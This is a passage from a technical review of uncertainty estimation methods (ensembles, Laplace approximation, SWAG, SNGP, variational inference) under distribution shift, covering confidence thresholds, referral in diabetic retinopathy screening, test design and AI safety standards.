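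Ensembles can still work when their members are fine-tuned. In 2025, Roschewitz and colleagues got their best results from ensembles of fine-tuned image foundation models. Success seems to depend on how differently the members behave after training, which a user can check by counting how often they choose different classes.

On text, some Bayesian methods had advantages over the plain ensemble, but each also had a drawback. Last-layer variational inference raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 65.5 to 69.5 per cent and in the worst group of comments from 42.0 to 53.7 per cent. It also made the network more overconfident on the reviews, raising ECE from 0.067 to 0.154. An ensemble of these networks lowered ECE to 0.105 and had the best NLL in the study on that dataset, so ensembling did help in this one case.

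SWAG was the best-calibrated method only on the worst group of comments, where it lowered ECE from 0.353 to 0.197, although Seligmann and colleagues single it out as the best-calibrated method on text. Across all comments, SWAG was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.152 compared with the plain network's 0.012. On Amazon reviews, dropout had a lower ECE than SWAG (0.020 against 0.032), and an ensemble of dropout networks had the lowest, at 0.012.

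### The Laplace approximation on WILDS

The Laplace approximation is attractive because it can turn an already trained network into a Bayesian one. In *Laplace Redux*, Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers had neglected it because they wrongly believed it was computationally demanding, hard to implement and inferior. By default, their software applies the approximation only to the last layer. It can also set the prior variance from the training data alone, by maximising an estimate of how probable those data are under the model.

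Daxberger and colleagues report that the method is competitive with more popular alternatives and requires much less computation. Seligmann and colleagues used the same software but found less consistent results. On iWildCam, the last-layer version lowered ECE from 0.140 to 0.053, although its NLL was slightly worse than the plain network's. On FMoW, it reduced accuracy from 51.8 to 37.1 per cent and raised ECE from 0.353 to 0.449.

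Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that Daxberger and colleagues obtained better results on WILDS, and think the main reason is that Daxberger's group started from networks the WILDS developers had already trained. The two groups also calculated predictions differently. Seligmann's group averaged predictions over ten random draws of the weights, whereas Daxberger's group warns that such sampling can work poorly and favours a formula based on the distribution of the logits.

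For a last-layer approximation, both calculations should agree if there are enough draws. Ten draws were too few on RxRx1, where using 100 raised accuracy from 1.0 to 6.1 per cent. On FMoW, 100 draws made no difference, and 1,000 raised accuracy in the worst region only from about 22 to 24 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the plain network. Having too few draws therefore explains at most part of the failure on FMoW.

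The results on CIFAR-10-C differ just as much. In the study that introduced the infinite-feature extension, last-layer Laplace more than halved the plain network's signed gap. In Seligmann and colleagues' study, the gap fell only from 0.217 to 0.203. The choice of prior variance may explain the difference. The method takes so little compute that it can be tried on any trained network, but users should compare its accuracy and NLL with the original network's before relying on it.

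### Distance-aware last layers

SNGP is designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs with a single network and a single pass. A Gaussian process in the last layer increases the variance of a prediction, and so lowers its confidence, when an image's features lie far from those of the training images. This works only if unfamiliar images also have unfamiliar features, so SNGP uses spectral normalisation to limit how much each layer can stretch its input. In a residual network, a tight enough limit also prevents a layer from mapping clearly different inputs to nearly the same features.

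In Seligmann and colleagues' tests, SNGP helped most on FMoW. It halved the plain network's ECE and had the best NLL of any single network on that dataset, but its accuracy fell from 51.8 to 41.2 per cent. On iWildCam and RxRx1 it was slightly worse calibrated than the plain network, and on the two text datasets it was about the same.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, SNGP had a signed gap of only 0.017 but an ECE of 0.084. The signed gap understates its miscalibration because some bins were overconfident and others underconfident, so their errors partly cancelled. SNGP was underconfident on clean images, as was the Gaussian process that Lehmann and colleagues placed on top of frozen encoders. The researchers did not tune SNGP's main confidence setting for CIFAR-10, so better results may be possible.

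SNGP therefore doesn't match an ensemble's results, but it runs one network instead of five. It may suit a device that has time for only one pass per image, if tests on the actual task show no large loss of accuracy.

### Four objections to ensembles

**Underconfidence on familiar data.** A 2021 study by Rahaman and Thiery, cited by Roschewitz and colleagues, found that ensembles are not necessarily better calibrated than their members. If the members are already calibrated, averaging tends to leave the ensemble underconfident. On clean CIFAR-10 images, an ensemble of dropout networks had an ECE of 0.031, compared with 0.008 for a single dropout network. Seligmann and colleagues therefore conclude that ensembling lowers confidence but does not automatically improve calibration.

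This drawback does not affect every ensemble. The ensemble of plain CIFAR-10 networks was almost perfectly calibrated on clean images because its individual members were overconfident. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that ensembling improved in-distribution calibration on their tasks. A temperature fitted after averaging can correct any underconfidence, but whether to use one depends on whether most of the data will resemble the training data.

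**Data augmentation.** Wen and colleagues reported in 2020 that combining ensembles with data augmentation can harm calibration. The reason is probably similar, in that some kinds of augmentation already make a network less confident and averaging lowers confidence further. Such effects added up in the SWAG networks, each of which was underconfident by 0.042 on clean images, while their ensemble was underconfident by 0.099. Anyone who combines ensembles with other techniques that lower confidence should therefore measure the signed gap of the finished ensemble, not just of its members.

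Abe and colleagues argued in 2022 that a larger single network may match an ensemble. The 2019 study is evidence against this, since its wider networks did no better under corruption, but that test covered only one small architecture and one increase in size. Later results from Minderer and colleagues and from Roschewitz and colleagues conflict on whether larger networks are better calibrated.

None of these studies fairly tests an ensemble against a single network that uses similar compute and is equally accurate on clean images. Until one does, the evidence favors ensembles for small and medium-sized image networks, but a user who can choose between an ensemble of small models and one much larger pretrained model should test both.

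**More exact Bayesian averaging can do worse.** Seligmann and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Izmailov and colleagues on the dangers of Bayesian averaging under covariate shift. The danger comes from weights that the training data do not constrain. Suppose a pixel near the edge is black (0) in every training image. The weight on that pixel is always multiplied by 0, so the data provide no information about it. In the exact Bayesian distribution, the weight keeps the full spread of the prior, whereas ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks the weight to 0.

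Noise at test time can then give the pixel a positive value. If 100 such pixels rise to 0.3 and the prior standard deviation is 0.5, they add a random amount to a first-layer sum, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.5^2 \times 0.3^2} = 1.5.$$

These pixels disturb each sampled network differently but don't affect the ordinary network. The disturbances pass through many nonlinear layers, so they don't simply cancel out in the average. The same can happen with any pattern of pixels that never varies in the training data, such as fine grain when the training photographs are all smooth.

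The HMC results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. Between clean images and severity 5, accuracy fell by 31 points with HMC, compared with 24 for the plain network and 21 for the ensemble. Calibration degraded much less. At severity 5, HMC's ECE was 0.055, slightly below the ensemble's 0.075, but its NLL was worse (1.23 against 0.94) because its predictions were less accurate. The objection therefore applies more to accuracy than to calibration, at least on this dataset. Other researchers have questioned whether these HMC samples represent the exact distribution, because separate runs did not agree well.

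A closer match to the Bayesian ideal does not guarantee better predictions. Seligmann and colleagues compared other methods with HMC under strong corruption, and an ensemble of iVON networks came closest to HMC's predictions. But its NLL was slightly worse than that of the plain ensemble, whose predictions were much further from HMC's.

### Costs and results by method

The training compute figures below are multiples of what one plain network needs and come mainly from Seligmann and colleagues' measurements. The results combine their study with the earlier ones.

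| Method | Training cost | Cost per prediction | Under corruption | Under natural shift | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 1 | 10 to 128 passes | Good when mild, overconfident when strong | Little gain on images, mixed on text | Strong for corruption, moderate for natural shift |
| Last-layer Laplace | About 1 | One pass and a small calculation | From almost no gain to a large one | Mixed, with a large loss of accuracy on FMoW | Weak, because implementations disagree |
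| SWAG | 1 to 1.5 | 10 to 50 passes | Close to an ensemble at severity 5 | Small gains on two of three image datasets | Moderate, from one broad study |
| Last-layer variational inference | 1.6 to 3.7 | One pass and a small calculation | Little or no gain in 2019 | More accurate on text but more overconfident | Moderate |
| Full variational inference | 5 to 6 | 10 to 128 passes | Good in one study, poor in another | Some gain on PovertyMap | Weak |
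| SNGP | Not reported | One pass | Small signed gap but uneven calibration | Better calibrated on FMoW but less accurate | Weak |
| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | Five passes | Best or close to best | Large gains on images, almost none on text | Strong for images, weak for text |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 5 to 7.5 | Five times that of SWAG | Best likelihood at severity 5, but underconfident | About equal to a plain ensemble on images | Moderate, from one broad study |
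| Ensemble of classifiers on frozen features | Little above 1 | One pass and a small calculation | Small and uneven gain | Not tested | Weak |

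## Confidence thresholds and test design under shift

Many systems act only on predictions whose confidence is above a threshold and leave the rest to a person or a slower model. Such a system can tolerate a network that is often wrong if most of its wrong answers have low confidence. Under shift, more wrong answers may have confidence above the threshold.

### What happens above the threshold

Suppose a system in the invented example of 1,000 images accepts only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9. It accepts the group at 0.95 and rejects the other two.

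| Images | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Rejected, right | Rejected, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 665 | 35 | 200 | 100 |
| Corrupted | 375 | 125 | 210 | 290 |

Corruption raises the error rate among accepted predictions from 5 to 25 per cent. The threshold rejects more images than before and catches 70 per cent of all mistakes, close to the 74 per cent it catches on clean images. But the network makes three times as many mistakes, so many more of them are accepted. A stricter threshold would not help, because this network's confidence never exceeds 0.95.

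The error rate among accepted predictions has two parts:

$$\text{error rate above } t = (1 - \text{mean confidence above } t) + \text{signed gap above } t.$$

If the network is calibrated, the second part is zero and the error rate cannot exceed $1 - t$, which is 10 per cent for a threshold of 0.9. In the example, the first part is 0.05 on both sets of images, and corruption raises the second part from 0 to 0.20.

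The signed gap over all predictions cannot replace the gap above the threshold. In the earlier example, the overall signed gap is zero because underconfident predictions below a threshold of 0.9 offset overconfident ones above it. A system using that threshold would still be wrong on 20 per cent of the predictions above it, instead of the expected 10.

Real networks make many such errors. Lehmann and colleagues counted the corrupted images with a wrong prediction, a confidence above 0.9 and an above-median change in features. These images, all of which would pass a confidence threshold of 0.9, made up about 14 per cent of all test images for the satellite encoders and 6 per cent for the photograph encoders.

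*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) compares classifiers that can abstain with an ideal one that rejects all its wrong predictions before any right ones. The real classifiers fell further behind this ideal as shift grew, in tests that included CIFAR-10-C and tissue slides from a new hospital.

### Why a statistical guarantee does not survive the shift

A threshold can come with a guarantee about its error rate. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, uses the Clopper-Pearson bound, which allows for the possibility that the calibration images were easy by chance. If a threshold accepts $m$ calibration images and $k$ of those predictions are wrong, the upper bound on the true error rate is

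$$U = \text{the } (1-\delta) \text{ quantile of } \mathrm{Beta}(k+1,\; m-k),$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the bound is too low. With 35 errors in 700 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 6.6 per cent.

Gogulapati tested such rules on CIFAR-10 with a target error rate of 5 per cent. With 1,000 labelled calibration images, a rule based on entropy accepted 84.8 per cent of the test images, and the network misclassified 2.05 per cent of those. The observed error was well below the target partly because the bound also corrected for a choice among 315 candidate rules. The study used only one network and did not test the rules under shift.

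The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same source as the calibration images. In the invented example, the bound of 6.6 per cent is valid for clean images but does not apply to corrupted images, which have a 25 per cent error rate. More calibration images would only bring the bound closer to 5 per cent.

Conformal prediction relies on a similar assumption. In *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), thresholds fitted on clean images produced prediction sets that contained the true class for 84.1 per cent of ImageNet images at brightness severity 3, but for only 5.3 per cent at contrast severity 5. At that contrast level, 75.7 per cent of the sets were empty, which a user could treat as abstention, but only about one in five of the non-empty sets contained the true class.

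### Referring uncertain patients to a doctor

The most detailed real case concerns diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can lead to blindness. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect at least moderate disease in retinal photographs. The system refers the most uncertain cases to a doctor, and the researchers score its predictions on the rest.

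The experiments used a 50-layer ResNet to compare a plain network with dropout and four kinds of variational inference. They also tested ensembles of three networks for every method. Each single method was trained six times from different random starts, and the settings were chosen without using any shifted images.

The benchmark contains two shifts:

- **Change of country.** The networks learned from 35,126 photographs in the American EyePACS collection. The shifted test set contains 2,929 photographs from the Indian APTOS collection, with different patients, different cameras and more visual flaws.
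- **Change of severity.** The networks learned only from patients with no, mild or moderate disease. The shifted test set contains 3,524 photographs of severe or proliferative disease, the two most advanced grades.

The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions among the patients the system kept after the change of country. "Variational inference" refers to the standard version.

| Method | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred | India, 70% referred |
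|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 11.4 | 4.1 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Dropout | 9.1 | 2.6 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 11.8 |
| Variational inference | 14.3 | 5.5 | 15.9 | 7.9 | 7.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 9.7 | 2.8 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 9.9 |
| Ensemble of variational networks | 12.2 | 4.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 6.0 |

Referring half of the patients to doctors caught about 82 per cent of the plain network's mistakes in the United States but only about 55 per cent in India, compared with the 50 per cent expected from referring patients at random. Dropout did no better in India. The deep ensemble caught about 70 per cent of its mistakes there and the ensemble of variational networks about 76 per cent, so referral still helped considerably for both ensembles.

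When the plain network kept only the 30 per cent of Indian patients with its most confident predictions, its error rate was slightly higher than with no referral.

Band and colleagues judge the country results more harshly, writing that most methods did no better than random referral. They base this on AUROC, which here measures how well the network separates sick patients from healthy ones. For the plain network, AUROC on the retained Indian patients fell from 92.2 per cent with no referral to 55.4 per cent, close to chance, with 70 per cent referred. Accuracy can still be 85.4 per cent if most of the retained patients belong to one class. Their verdict is consistent with the accuracy results for the plain network and dropout, but too severe for those of the ensembles and standard variational inference.

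A hospital could easily have missed the problem, because the plain network's AUROC before referral was higher in India than in the United States (92.2 against 87.4 per cent). The network was also more uncertain about the Indian photograph in only 37.6 per cent of random pairs of one Indian and one American photograph. A threshold fixed on American data would therefore probably have referred fewer patients in India, whereas the threshold in the invented example at least rejected more images after corruption.

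The benchmark ranks the patients in each test group by uncertainty and refers a set share of them, rather than applying a fixed threshold. The results therefore show how well uncertainty ranks mistakes above correct predictions. A clinic using a fixed threshold would also face an unexpected number of referrals.

Referral worked much better under the change of severity. All these patients are sick, so the only possible mistake is to miss the disease. The plain network detected it in 74.4 per cent of them, and in 93.2 per cent of those it kept after referring half. With dropout, the rate rose from 86.4 to 99.5 per cent. The exception was a variant called radial variational inference, which still missed the disease in about 40 per cent of the patients it kept. Referral probably worked better here because many signs of severe disease are stronger versions of the moderate signs in the training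 images.

Dropout was thus the best single method under one shift and among the worst under the other. Its calibration on American data did not predict this. In the country task, dropout had an in-distribution ECE of 0.03, the lowest of any single network, while standard variational inference had the highest, at 0.11. But variational inference made far fewer mistakes than dropout on the retained Indian patients.

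### A pretrained encoder moved to another collection

*Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) tested referral with a newer kind of model, RETFound, which is a large network pretrained on retinal images. Mardhani froze RETFound and trained small classifiers on its features, including one modelled on the distance-aware method SNGP.

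On 366 APTOS photographs, this classifier missed three sick patients. After it deferred the 73 most uncertain cases, it missed none among the remaining 293. This improvement depends on only three patients, and Mardhani may have used the same photographs to choose the classifier.

Mardhani then ran the classifier unchanged on 1,878 photographs from another collection, DDR. It missed 616 of about 844 sick patients, and its ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.217. Deferring the most uncertain fifth of cases caught only 16 per cent of the missed patients and left 519 among the accepted cases. Deferring a random fifth would have caught 20 per cent on average.

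The features were still useful. A different classifier that Mardhani trained on DDR missed 129 patients, and referring a fifth of all cases reduced this to 72. The failure therefore came largely from moving the trained last layer between collections. Mardhani did not move the plain classifier in the same way, so it is unclear whether the SNGP-style layer made the failure worse.

### Testing the model together with its threshold

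A useful test starts from the conditions in which people will use the system. For a roadside camera, these might include night, rain, low sun, a dirty lens and a replacement camera. Real photographs of each condition are best, but artificial corruption can fill the gaps. Testers should match the strength of the corruption to real examples where they can, because a standard severity level is a poor guide. Lehmann and colleagues point out that a blur of the same size in pixels covers different distances on the ground in different satellite datasets.

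The developers then freeze the network, the recalibration and the threshold. Each step before the freeze needs its own data. Gogulapati used separate images to train the network, select its final version, fit the scores and set the threshold, and kept the official test set for the end. If the developers have labelled images from the new conditions, they may use some of them before the freeze. Band and colleagues found that using 733 Indian photographs to choose settings improved referral in India, even though no network was trained on them. Images used this way must stay out of the final test, and the developers should report using them.

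For every condition, the testers should report:

- accuracy and the signed gap
- ECE, with the number and type of bins
- the Brier score
- the share of predictions above the threshold
- the error rate among those predictions

The share of predictions above the confidence threshold belongs in the list because a system can achieve a low error rate by accepting almost no predictions, as the rescue robot's object detector did. If it accepts none, its error rate is undefined, not zero.

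Testers should report the worst condition as well as the average over conditions. If the invented clean and corrupted sets are pooled, the error rate among predictions above the threshold is 13 per cent, which does not describe either set. When many conditions are tested on few images, the worst result will partly reflect chance, so each error rate needs an uncertainty interval.

These intervals determine how many images the test needs. Even if every accepted prediction is correct, the test needs 59 of them to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below 5 per cent, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Showing this for ten conditions at once takes 104 accepted predictions per condition, using a simple correction for multiple tests. If the network rejects half the images, the test needs twice as many images as accepted predictions. Neighbouring patches or video frames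 do not count as separate evidence, as the rescue robot's terrain test showed.

Developers should also repeat training from several random starts, because results can vary much more under shift than on familiar data. In Band and colleagues' study, with 70 per cent of patients referred, the error bar on the plain network's AUROC was 1.1 points for American patients and 4.3 for Indian ones. The deep ensemble's error bars were 0.5 and 7.3 points, respectively. Repeating training shows whether one method is reliably better than another, but the network that is deployed still needs its own test.

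Good calibration on in-distribution data is not enough reason to choose one model over another, because rankings often change under shift. An underconfident network can even have a lower ECE on corrupted images than on clean ones. For a system that uses a confidence threshold, it is better to set a maximum error rate for the worst condition and then compare how many cases each model can handle within that limit.

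### Conditions nobody listed

Such a test covers only the conditions on the list. A complete list is impractical because conditions can occur together. Ten conditions at five severities require 50 tests, and testing all pairs of conditions at every combination of severities adds another 1,125. Test designers may also fail to anticipate other changes, such as a new disease or an unusual camera fault.

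Testers can estimate how well a system handles unfamiliar conditions by keeping one family of test conditions secret from its developers. This gives some evidence, but only about the kinds of conditions the testers could imagine.

Monitoring can find some of the remaining problems after deployment. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends statistical tests that compare the features of new inputs with those of old ones. These tests need no labels, but they do not show whether the error rate has risen. The share of accepted predictions is even easier to track, but a network can be more certain in a place where referral works worse, as happened with the Indian photographs.

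People can check more directly by reviewing a random sample of accepted predictions. In the invented example, if they reviewed 20 and raised an alarm when at least four were wrong, they would detect the corrupted condition about 77 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm on clean images less than 2 per cent of the time. The review must include confident predictions, because the errors that matter here are the ones the system does not refer for human review.

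### What safety documents ask for

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses unsafe vehicle behaviour that results from "output insufficiencies" in AI systems, among other causes. A confident misclassification in fog seems to fit that description. According to ISO's summary, the document describes safety-related properties that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO also states that the document does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. The summary gives no limit on calibration error and no procedure for testing confidence in bad weather.

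EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published guidance for machine learning that assists people or works at the next level of automation. Its official summary emphasises learning assurance, explainability and an ethics-based assessment, but mentions no specific requirement for confidence under changed conditions. Argüello Ron and colleagues connect confidence under such conditions to the EU AI Act, whose Articles 13 and 15 concern transparency, accuracy and robustness. Reporting the share of labelled pixels alongside ECE is their own proposal for meeting the Act's aims.
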